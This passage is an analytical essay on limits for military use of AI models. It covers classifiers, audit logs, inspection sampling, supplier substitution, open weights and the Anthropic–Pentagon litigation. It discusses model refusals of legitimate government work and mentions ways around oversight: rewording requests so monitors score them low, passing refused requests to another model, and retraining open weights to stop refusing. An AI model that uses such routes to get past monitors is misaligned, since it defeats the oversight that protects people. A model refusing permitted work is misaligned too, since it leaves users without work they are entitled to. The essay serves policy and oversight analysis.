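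Restricting a model to the cloud excludes some weapon designs and makes others less practical, but it doesn't prevent the model from ranking targets at a headquarters. A drone whose radio link is jammed can't reach a distant server, and a missile in its last second of flight can't wait for a reply. However, a slow drone with a good link could send a picture, wait three seconds for the answer and then attack. A model in the cloud could also write the recognition software that engineers later load onto the drone.

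OpenAI also keeps control of its "safety stack", the classifiers and other protections around the model. It can run and update them during the contract, which Anthropic could not do with Claude Gov. OpenAI says this will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines.

That claim is hard to believe for autonomous weapons. A classifier that reads prompts can detect mentions of drones and targets, but much legitimate work on a military network will also mention them. The prompts may not show whether a person approved the attack, because that decision is made at another screen. The contract allows all lawful purposes, so OpenAI's classifiers would also have to distinguish a forbidden strike from many permitted ones that produce similar text.

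The staffing safeguard could fill part of this gap. OpenAI promises that engineers with security clearances will work alongside the government and that cleared safety researchers will be "in the loop". Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that its staff approve attacks, as a human in the loop on a strike would. Contract papers that The Intercept obtained show that OpenAI engineers can go to combatant commands, the headquarters that run US military operations. An engineer there might see that a team has connected the model to a weapon, which no classifier could infer from text.

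It is less clear whether the engineer could do anything about it. The engineer's main job is to help the customer use the product, and the military decides which rooms and files the engineer can access. Secrecy rules may also prevent the engineer from describing the problem to managers without a clearance. A useful staffing clause would name a cleared executive whom staff must inform and give that person the power to suspend the service. Outsiders cannot check whether the contract's blacked-out section on system oversight contains such a clause. The papers released for Google and xAI have no such section, but those companies' contracts for classified networks are still to come.

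Critics have raised several objections to the agreement. In a memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". He was a competitor who had just lost the business, and Anthropic's own layer could not stop anything either. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, objects that AI companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products. She wants independent assessment, a demand that applies equally to Anthropic and OpenAI. Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at Cambridge, told The Intercept that she doubts the supposed contractual limits because the laboratories work so closely with the Pentagon.

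Another criticism is that human responsibility is harder for an inspector to verify than human oversight. The Decoder's *OpenAI signs Pentagon deal for classified AI networks* contrasts Anthropic's demand for human oversight of autonomous weapons with the human responsibility that Altman asked for. Oversight before a strike should leave a record, such as a timestamped approval, but an army could satisfy the responsibility principle by naming an officer afterwards.

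### Logs that somebody else reads

Claude Gov's monitor shows that software can record risk scores on a classified network without sending anything to the supplier. A military might accept a log more readily than a safeguard that blocks requests, because a log cannot interrupt an operation. But no one with a reason to look for breaches reads the log.

The log must also cover more than prompts, because an inspector looking for a breach of a ban on autonomous weapons needs to match the model's output with the record of who ordered the strike. If the model labels an object a truck at 14:03:10 and a drone fires two seconds later with no approval on file, the inspector has found a likely breach. The prompt log alone would show only an ordinary question about a picture.

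A ban on target nomination by AI would be easier to audit. If the data Maven passes along with each nomination had to name the person or program that first proposed the target, an inspector could search for entries that name a program. Staff could still enter a model's suggestion as their own, so the inspector would also have to compare their entries with the model's recent output to them.

The unit that uses the model should not be able to edit the log. Engineers can make tampering visible by adding to each entry a short code calculated from the previous entry, so that removing or changing an entry breaks the sequence. They can also send a copy of each entry to another office as it is made. Neither measure helps if a unit uses a model that isn't connected to the log, so the inspector also needs a full list of the models on the network.

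Several bodies could read the logs of a model used in targeting. The Pentagon has an inspector general who investigates misconduct, and committees of Congress have staff with clearances. A panel of outside specialists with clearances would be more independent, though it would depend on the military for access. No public contract or rule seems to give any of them regular access to those logs. European law does not provide that access either, because the EU's AI Act excludes defence entirely, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*.

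A government auditor with security clearance could do the inspections instead of the supplier. A commander has good reasons to keep a private company from reading his plans, but much weaker reasons to keep them from the auditor.

### When one supplier refuses

All these measures can work only if the armed force still uses the supplier's model. When Anthropic refused to drop its two exclusions, the Pentagon turned to other suppliers. By May 2026 it had agreements for classified networks with seven companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Google, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026).

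In September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of classified work had moved off Anthropic and that all the work on Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Maven's users now had ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Michael, who had an obvious interest in describing the change as a success, said users liked the newer ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok much faster than either.

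Other accounts describe a slower change. The Pentagon announced in October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* carries a BBC report from that month. Several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that Claude was embedded in Maven and had still been in use the week before, including in operations against Iran. This contradicts Michael, unless the work he meant excluded part of Maven. The disagreement matters for enforcement because people who cannot establish which model the main US targeting system runs are unlikely to be able to check whether that model stays within its limits.

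Removing Claude took effort. Hegseth had set a six-month deadline on 27 February. Financial Express' *Anthropic can still be used by Trump's Pentagon* reports that a later Pentagon memo allowed exemptions for critical missions where "no viable alternative exists". Contractors also struggled to certify that their products contained nothing from Anthropic. So one supplier's refusal can cause a delay of several months and some cost, but it does not prevent the use if another company offers a similar model on looser terms.

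The chance that every supplier refuses a piece of work falls quickly as the number of suppliers grows. If seven companies decide independently and each has a 70% chance of refusing, the chance that all seven refuse is about 8%. If each has a 90% chance of refusing, the chance rises to about 48%. Companies influence each other, so a shared public commitment could raise these figures, but a company that broke the commitment would get the contract.

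The Pentagon also wants to use several models at once. Michael told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake, because the leading company changes so often. This is sensible purchasing, but it weakens the limits trained into each model. If ChatGPT refuses a request, an officer can give it to Grok, and software could pass it on automatically. A request then fails only if every model refuses it.

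### Models with no supplier in control

A developer that releases a model's weights gives up most of its remaining power over how armed forces use the model. An armed force can download the model, run it on a closed network without the safeguard classifiers, and retrain it until it stops refusing. The licence may forbid military use, but the developer cannot recall the copies, and a ministry that ignored the licence would lose only technical support.

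Companies with open-weight models have sought defence work for some time. Hays (2024), in *The new ‘land grab’ for AI companies, from Meta to OpenAI*, placed Meta, which developed the Llama models, among the firms competing for military contracts. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI all have agreements for classified networks and have also released open-weight models. Reflection has set out to build such models. The agreements do not establish that the military runs those companies' open-weight models.

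An armed force can go further and train its own model. Few could afford to build a language model as capable as the best commercial ones, but a model that recognises tanks in drone footage is far smaller, and the military has the footage to train it. The Intercept cites an August 2026 report in the *New York Times* on fully autonomous drones guided by machine-learning software running on Nvidia chips. A language-model company's ban on autonomous weapons does not apply to software like this.

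Supplier limits therefore work best while commercial models are clearly better than the alternatives, and for tasks that need a large model. Spotting a truck doesn't need one, though summarising thousands of intercepted messages may. A limit meant to last has to bind the armed force itself. An inspector who can read Maven's records can check a strike whether the recommendation came from Claude, Grok or the Army's own software.

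### What would show that a limit had held

The absence of known breaches is weak evidence that the limits are being followed if nobody outside the unit could have noticed a breach. A supplier's statement that it has seen no misuse means little if it cannot see how its AI is used. A search of the right records would be better evidence, provided it had a good chance of finding any breach.

In a hypothetical month, staff on a classified network use the model in 10,000 sessions, and 20 of those sessions break the rule. An inspector who reads 150 sessions at random has about a 26% chance of finding at least one of the 20. To have a 95% chance, the inspector must read about 1,400. At ten minutes a session, that takes 233 hours instead of 25.

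Risk scores could greatly reduce the number of sessions an inspector has to read. If 16 of the 20 breaches are among the 500 highest-scoring sessions, an inspector who reads 150 of those 500 at random is more than 99% likely to find at least one breach. He should still read some low-scoring sessions, because a careful user will word a forbidden request so that it scores low. The scores that Claude Gov recorded could have been used this way if an inspector had read them.

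The inspector also has to know how reliably the search finds forbidden uses. Testers could measure this by staging forbidden uses on a copy of the system without live weapons, much as a headquarters could test its reviewers with false targets. Some of the staged uses should consist of prompts that each look innocent on their own. A month in which no real breaches are found is reassuring only if the monitor and the inspector catch most of the staged ones.

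If the limits are trained into the model, an inspector needs to check that the copy in use is the one the supplier tested. A computer can calculate a short fingerprint from the model's parameter file, and this fingerprint changes if anyone alters the file. The military could give the inspector the fingerprint without revealing any prompts. The inspector would then test the deployed system with a set of requests, because the instructions and software around an unchanged model can still alter what it does.

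Many of the inspection results could be published without exposing operations. A yearly report could give the number of sessions examined, the share of staged breaches the inspectors caught, the number of real breaches, and what happened to the people responsible. It should also list the times the limit stopped something a commander wanted to do. If there are none, either nobody tested the limit or it never blocked anyone, and inspectors should be able to tell which from the logs.

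## Why armed forces resist limits set by suppliers

Inspectors can check a limit only if the armed force has accepted it. The Pentagon worked under Anthropic's limits for about two years, then spent much of 2026 trying to remove the limits and, later, to remove Anthropic as a supplier. Anthropic sued, and the lawsuits required officials to give their reasons in writing, which created an unusually detailed public record of why a military objects to a supplier's terms.

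### From a contract term to two lawsuits

The Pentagon and Anthropic got on well until autumn 2025. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and then cleared it for Top Secret work, when Anthropic's usage limits were already in place. The dispute began when the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, its in-house AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

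On 9 January 2026 Hegseth made the demand general policy. His memorandum on AI strategy promised "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism" and ordered staff to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. The D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026), an early ruling from the federal appeals court in Washington, quotes the memorandum's requirement that models be "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Hegseth was therefore objecting to supplier limits in general, and Anthropic was the supplier that refused to give them up.

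Amodei and Michael traded emails and draft wording all winter. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He also said that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

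President Trump responded on social media the next afternoon, over an hour before the deadline. He ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies that depended on it, such as the Pentagon, six months to do so. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. On 3 March he signed designations under two laws. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

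Anthropic sued on 9 March, challenging one designation in San Francisco and the other in Washington. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March. In Washington, three appeals judges declined on 8 April to suspend the second designation while they considered it. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage the military's choice of AI suppliers during a war, and expressly left open whether the designation was legal. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the decision a "resounding victory for military readiness", as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

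The final rulings also went in opposite directions. On 27 August Lin decided nearly every claim in Anthropic's favour. On 25 September the Washington court upheld the designation before it by two votes to one. Anthropic asked that court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Case* page still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear it, because that court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are too few to support a confident forecast, and full appeals courts rarely rehear cases.

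Both rulings stand for now. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Lin's ruling still blocks the ban across the rest of the government and Hegseth's order that contractors cut all ties with Anthropic.

### How two courts reached opposite results

The courts applied different statutes. Lin's case involved Section 3252, which Congress wrote after becoming worried in 2010 that a global technology industry left military networks open to attack. The Washington case involved Section 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The two statutes define a supply chain risk similarly, with a few differences in wording.

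| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise *subvert* a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise *manipulate* a product |
| Does it require bad intent? | Yes | No, by two votes to one |
| Ruling | For Anthropic | For the Pentagon |

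Lin found little evidence that Anthropic was an adversary. The government's whole rationale came from a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced the punishment. In it, he warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. By August the government's lawyers had backed away from that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Their remaining argument was that the Pentagon could not trust a company that criticised it in the press. Lin ruled that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had misused the statute.

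Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote the Washington opinion. His argument on the statute runs as follows:

1. The law covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" the design or operation of a product.
2. To manipulate something can simply mean to "arrange, operate, or control" it, with no bad motive.
3. Anthropic trains Claude not to perform certain tasks, which controls how Claude operates.
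4. So the law applies to Anthropic, however honest its reasons.

The definition of "manipulate" comes from Anthropic's petition for rehearing, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. According to the petition, the majority's test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The National Law Review adds that the majority accepted Lin's finding of no hostile motive as reasonable under her statute. The two courts therefore agree that Anthropic is not a saboteur, but they disagree about free speech, and the difference between the statutes does not explain that disagreement.

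The courts disagreed about why the Pentagon punished Anthropic. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon had accepted the usage limits for two years, so the limits alone could not explain the punishment. The majority replaced that explanation with the opposite one, noting that the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years, so the advocacy could not explain it. The two causes are hard to separate because Anthropic refused the final demand and publicly criticised it at almost the same time. The January memorandum supports the majority, since it required the same clause from every supplier. But Hegseth's announcement supports Lin. In it he complained of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" and forbade thousands of other companies to trade with Anthropic, which a buyer who only needs a different contract does not usually do.

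Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Anthropic did not fit even the broader definition. At the hearing in May she had already called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*). Her reading relies on the ordinary legal rule that a general phrase at the end of a list takes its meaning from the items before it. For example, if a train company forbids passengers to "slash, deface or otherwise alter" a seat, a passenger who lowers the armrest has altered the seat but would not be fined. Henderson argued that "otherwise manipulate" should likewise cover only deceptive or subversive acts, because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", whereas Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly.

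The majority has a fair point about the text. Congress attached "maliciously" to one verb and not to "manipulate", and it wrote "any person" instead of the older law's "an adversary". But the majority's reading is too broad. The National Law Review suggests that a software company could now count as a supply chain risk because it can cut off a customer who doesn't pay, or because it can send out updates. Every AI developer would also count as manipulating its models, because it trains them to behave in some ways and not others. The Secretary must still find a significant risk to national security and no reasonable, less intrusive remedy, but the court deferred to him on both. It accepted that he could prefer a "clean break" to checking each system that used Claude.

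The courts also seem to disagree about whether Anthropic can enforce the two exclusions. Lin treated them as contract terms that the company had no technical means to enforce, while Katsas wrote that it was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". Both can be right, because Anthropic could not alter a copy of Claude that the Pentagon was already running, but it could have trained the next version to refuse more.

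### Who has the right to decide

Officials most often object that supplier limits give a private company authority over the military. Trump accused Anthropic of trying to make the military obey the company's terms of service "instead of our Constitution". Hegseth accused it of wanting "veto power over the operational decisions" of the armed forces. After the September ruling, Michael wrote that troops would sleep better knowing that no private company could insert its opinions into the chain of command.

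This claim is about which humans should have authority, since people also wrote Anthropic's terms. Generals answer to a president whom voters can remove, and Congress controls their budget, whereas Amodei answers to a board and investors. The point is serious because a company might have worse reasons than Anthropic's for setting limits. If a supplier's owners disliked one of America's allies, they could forbid the use of their model to defend it, and voters could do nothing about them. Anyone who defends Anthropic's right to set limits has to accept that other companies would have the same right.

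Amodei did not dispute the principle, writing that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. In a statement quoted in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*, he said the exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". Similarly, a manufacturer that rates a lorry for ten tonnes rules out some loads without taking command of the convoy. The buyer knows the limit in advance and can plan around it or buy a different lorry.

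The comparison fits the exclusion of autonomous weapons better than the exclusion of surveillance. Anthropic's case against autonomous weapons was mostly about what Claude could do reliably, which a manufacturer is well placed to judge. Its case against surveillance was partly technical, because Anthropic feared that Claude would collect more about Americans than the user intended. But it was also about democratic values, on which Anthropic has no special expertise. The company told the court that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values".

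Anthropic also weakened its position with an offer it reportedly made on 4 December 2025. According to Michael's sworn statement, its leaders said the Pentagon could telephone in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits. Michael called this an "approval role" in operations. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy, but Michael's complaint about this offer is reasonable. A commander can decide alone within a fixed limit, but having to telephone for an exception gives a company executive a say in the decision, possibly during an operation. If a limit needs exceptions, a government official should grant them. For instance, the Secretary of Defense could do so in writing and send a copy to Congress.

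Elected leaders' authority over the armed forces doesn't by itself entitle them to a company's product on any terms they like. A company can decline to sell unless a law such as the Defense Production Act compels it, and the Pentagon can buy from someone else. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Lin wrote that the Pentagon's freedom to choose its supplier was undisputed. Anthropic challenged only the extra punishment. Lawfare, a national security law site, likewise wrote of the government's case in San Francisco that officials need no extraordinary powers to stop using a vendor.

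Writers outside government who side with the Pentagon tend to overlook this distinction. In *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, published on a conservative legal blog, Eastman (2026) says Hegseth's central point is that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. That is true, but Anthropic had agreed to leave. Thayer (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, is more careful in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, and that officials can't end a court's review just by mentioning national security. He objects to a supplier staying in a critical system while reserving control over lawful uses of it, because commanders then don't know what they can count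 on.

Thayer filed the only outside brief supporting the Pentagon in the Washington case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket. A much wider range of people filed briefs for Anthropic, including some who had run the institutions whose authority was supposedly at stake. Among them were former civilian heads of the armed services, retired senior officers, former national security officials, and President Obama's former defense secretary Leon Panetta. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief in their personal capacities, although their employers stood to gain from Anthropic's removal. These people opposed the designation, but they did not necessarily all want the limits. A retired general could easily think that Anthropic's terms were unworkable and that the Pentagon should have responded by cancelling the contract.

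Armed forces elsewhere also insist on the commander's authority. *JUSTICE* reports that in the Israeli army only a commander can make the final decision to use force. That rule is about machines and subordinates, not suppliers' contracts. But an army that takes the rule seriously has little reason to object to a ban on fully autonomous weapons, because such weapons also take the final decision away from the commander. The commander's authority, which the Pentagon cited against Anthropic's terms, therefore supports one of the two limits in them, the ban on fully autonomous weapons.

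### Whether the model will work when it is needed

Another worry is that a limited model might stop in the middle of an operation. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". He also wrote that a critical defence system that relied on Claude might "fail to engage". In San Francisco, the government's lawyers went further and suggested that Anthropic could secretly change a model before delivery to reflect the company's own moral judgments, even if it had signed a contract allowing all lawful uses.

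The evidence for this fear consists of refusals by Claude and an argument about an operation. Katsas noted that restrictions built into Claude had stopped it from doing tasks that government users asked for. The refusals that the government's lawyers relied on in San Francisco occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), where staff were using the commercial Claude rather than Claude Gov.

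Lin gave the incident little weight. She found nothing to suggest that the CDC thought Anthropic had introduced the limits maliciously, or even carelessly, or that it was unhappy with how the company fixed them. That answers the charge of sabotage, but it doesn't fully answer Katsas. A scientist whose question about a virus goes unanswered can wait while the supplier and its partners fix the problem, but a missile crew can't, whether or not the refusal was deliberate.

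The disputed operation was apparently the capture of Maduro. Katsas treated the disagreement over whether Anthropic's terms allowed Claude to be used in it as a reason for the Pentagon to doubt the model. Lin noted that the record doesn't show what the Anthropic executive questioned. The executive might have been asking whether Claude could do the task or whether the task was right. Either way, Anthropic took no step to stop it.

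The Pentagon could reduce the risk by testing, since its staff try out every new Claude model before they approve it. Testing is good at finding common refusals but often misses rare ones. Suppose a model refuses one legitimate request in 1,000. Testers who try 500 realistic prompts have about a 61% chance of seeing no refusals, and they would need about 3,000 prompts to cut that chance to 5%. The refusal rate matters more in automated work than in conversation. If a program sends the model 50 requests in a row to prepare one plan, and a single refusal stops it, nearly 5% of the plans will stall.

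These figures support ordinary engineering precautions more than a ban on limits. A program can reword and resubmit a refused request, pass it to a person, or fall back on older software. A headquarters that can't prepare a strike when its language model refuses a request also couldn't prepare one if the network went down. For a system such as missile defence, where a few seconds decide the result, designers should not depend on a language model accepting a request.

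Officials also did not consistently act as if they feared sabotage. Hegseth threatened to force Anthropic to keep supplying the Pentagon only days before he declared it a danger to the Pentagon's systems. Michael was still close to a deal after the designation had been signed. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it. The government offered Lin no evidence of an innocent explanation, though one is possible, since an agency may accept a risk in defensive cybersecurity that it would not accept in a weapon.

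### The same doubt without the limits

At the May hearing, the two judges who later formed the majority said unpredictability itself was a problem. "You still have this concern that the model is still unpredictable," Katsas said, and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both descriptions are accurate, but the government conceded in San Francisco that they also apply to ChatGPT and Grok, which replaced Claude.

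Anthropic and the Pentagon both based their arguments on Claude's unreliability. The Pentagon feared that Claude would fail to act against a real target, while Anthropic feared that it would act against a false one and so wanted a person involved before a weapon fired. Removing the limits addresses only the Pentagon's fear.

In a hypothetical month, staff send a model 10,000 legitimate requests. It refuses ten and gets 200 of the rest wrong. If the supplier removed every restriction, the model would answer the ten it had refused, probably getting some of them wrong, and would still get the other 200 wrong. Refusals are also easier to deal with than wrong answers, because an officer knows at once that he has no answer and can do the work another way, while a wrong answer usually looks just like a right one.

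The Pentagon has a good answer to this arithmetic. Unlike random mistakes, refusals follow the supplier's policy, so they may not be spread evenly. Ten refusals scattered over a month are a nuisance, but ten in one night, all during the operation that most resembles what the supplier trained the model to avoid, could lose a battle.

But a model's mistakes cluster too. They are most frequent where conditions differ from the training data, as they often do in a new war, when an enemy may use new decoys or put its troops in civilian vans. Clustering is therefore a reason to distrust any model at the start of a campaign, with or without limits, and especially one that controls a weapon that fires with nobody watching. An armed force that thinks a model too unpredictable to carry a supplier's restrictions should find it hard to justify letting the same model choose targets alone.

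Under the September ruling, the Pentagon may exclude one unpredictable supplier and keep others if it has reasonable grounds to fear the excluded one more. Anthropic gave it those grounds by being open about its limits. A competitor that trained similar refusals into its model but did not disclose them would have looked safer, at least until a user encountered one.

### What rivals accept

Officials also argue that an enemy's engineers won't write restrictions into their targeting software, so an army that accepts restrictions will be slower or weaker than one that doesn't. Hegseth said in January that the Pentagon would not use AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

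How much a limit hinders an armed force depends on what it forbids. Anthropic's exclusions still let the Pentagon use Claude to sort intelligence, rank targets and choose weapons, the tasks that produced the recorded gains in speed. The exclusion of domestic surveillance does not hinder troops fighting a foreign army. Only the exclusion of fully autonomous weapons could put them at a disadvantage, and only when there is no time for a person to take part.

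Requiring a person to approve each shot can make a defence fail. Suppose 60 attack drones reach a base over three minutes, and an officer needs ten seconds to approve each shot. He can approve only 18 shots before the attack is over, and the other 42 drones get through. A weapon that needs no approval could fire at all of them. But Anthropic's exclusion of *fully* autonomous weapons arguably leaves room for a defence system that an operator can switch off. The base could also use a small recognition program on its own launcher, which would be faster than a large language model and fall outside Anthropic's terms. The exclusion would mainly deprive armed forces of offensive weapons that hunt for targets over a wide area with their radio links jammed. With those weapons, a mistaken attack is also hardest to notice and impossible to call off.

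A country that gives up a weapon because it is unreliable loses less than the argument assumes, because an enemy that uses the weapon gets its errors as well as its speed, and some of those errors will hit the enemy's own side. But if autonomous weapons become reliable enough to win battles, an army without them would be at a serious disadvantage, and a restriction that Anthropic based on the weakness of current models would lose much of its justification. Amodei's public statement seems to allow for this, since he wrote that some uses are beyond what "today's technology can safely and reliably do".

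Hegseth told Amodei that Anthropic's competitors had never raised such concerns. This was true of their public dealings with him, and it made Anthropic easier to replace, but it doesn't show that the concerns were mistaken. Suppliers who want the same contract have a reason to keep quiet, and that reason became much stronger after February. Trade associations for government contractors told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 employees of AI companies told her that the punishment would discourage professionals from discussing the risks openly.

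### Whether the law is already enough

Hegseth argued that the Pentagon must have Claude for "every LAWFUL purpose", and Michael wrote in his memo that the risk began growing when Anthropic insisted on terms "beyond what is in the law". On this view, the laws Congress passes and the treaties the United States has joined already determine what its forces may do. A supplier's limit is therefore either redundant or an attempt to forbid what elected lawmakers have allowed.

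Anthropic's reply was strongest on surveillance. Amodei wrote to Michael that AI makes possible a kind of surveillance "that existing law was not written to address". Many legal protections have depended on the labour needed to watch people, and Anthropic's test with invented social media accounts suggests how much less is needed now. Reading 10,000 such files would take an analyst 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of work. A hundred copies of Claude Mythos Preview could finish in about 18 hours. If the law lets an agency read public posts, it permits both methods, although the lawmakers who wrote it could only have had human reading in mind.

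On weapons, the law leaves more to the Pentagon's judgment than Hegseth's wording suggests. The main American text on autonomous weapons is a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite, so a Pentagon promise to obey the rules is worth less than it would be if someone else set them. It also matters who interprets the law. Four federal judges took six months to rule on whether Anthropic was a supply chain risk, and they split evenly. A dispute over whether a particular use of AI in a strike is lawful would rarely reach a judge, and never before the strike.

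The best response to this is that Congress should change the law if it is out of date, and that a company's terms are a poor substitute for legislation. Amodei doesn't seem to disagree, as he has called for regulation of all the leading US AI companies, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. But Congress had not acted when the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop its limits, and the Pentagon's position did not depend on whether Congress would.

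Henderson wrote in dissent that, under the September ruling, a contractor who wants to keep a restriction that the Secretary dislikes can for now "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". If the full court leaves the ruling in place, a supplier that sees a gap in the law will have good reason to ask Congress to close it instead of trying to close it by contract. A limit that Congress wrote would apply to every supplier's model, and officials could not object that unelected people had written it.
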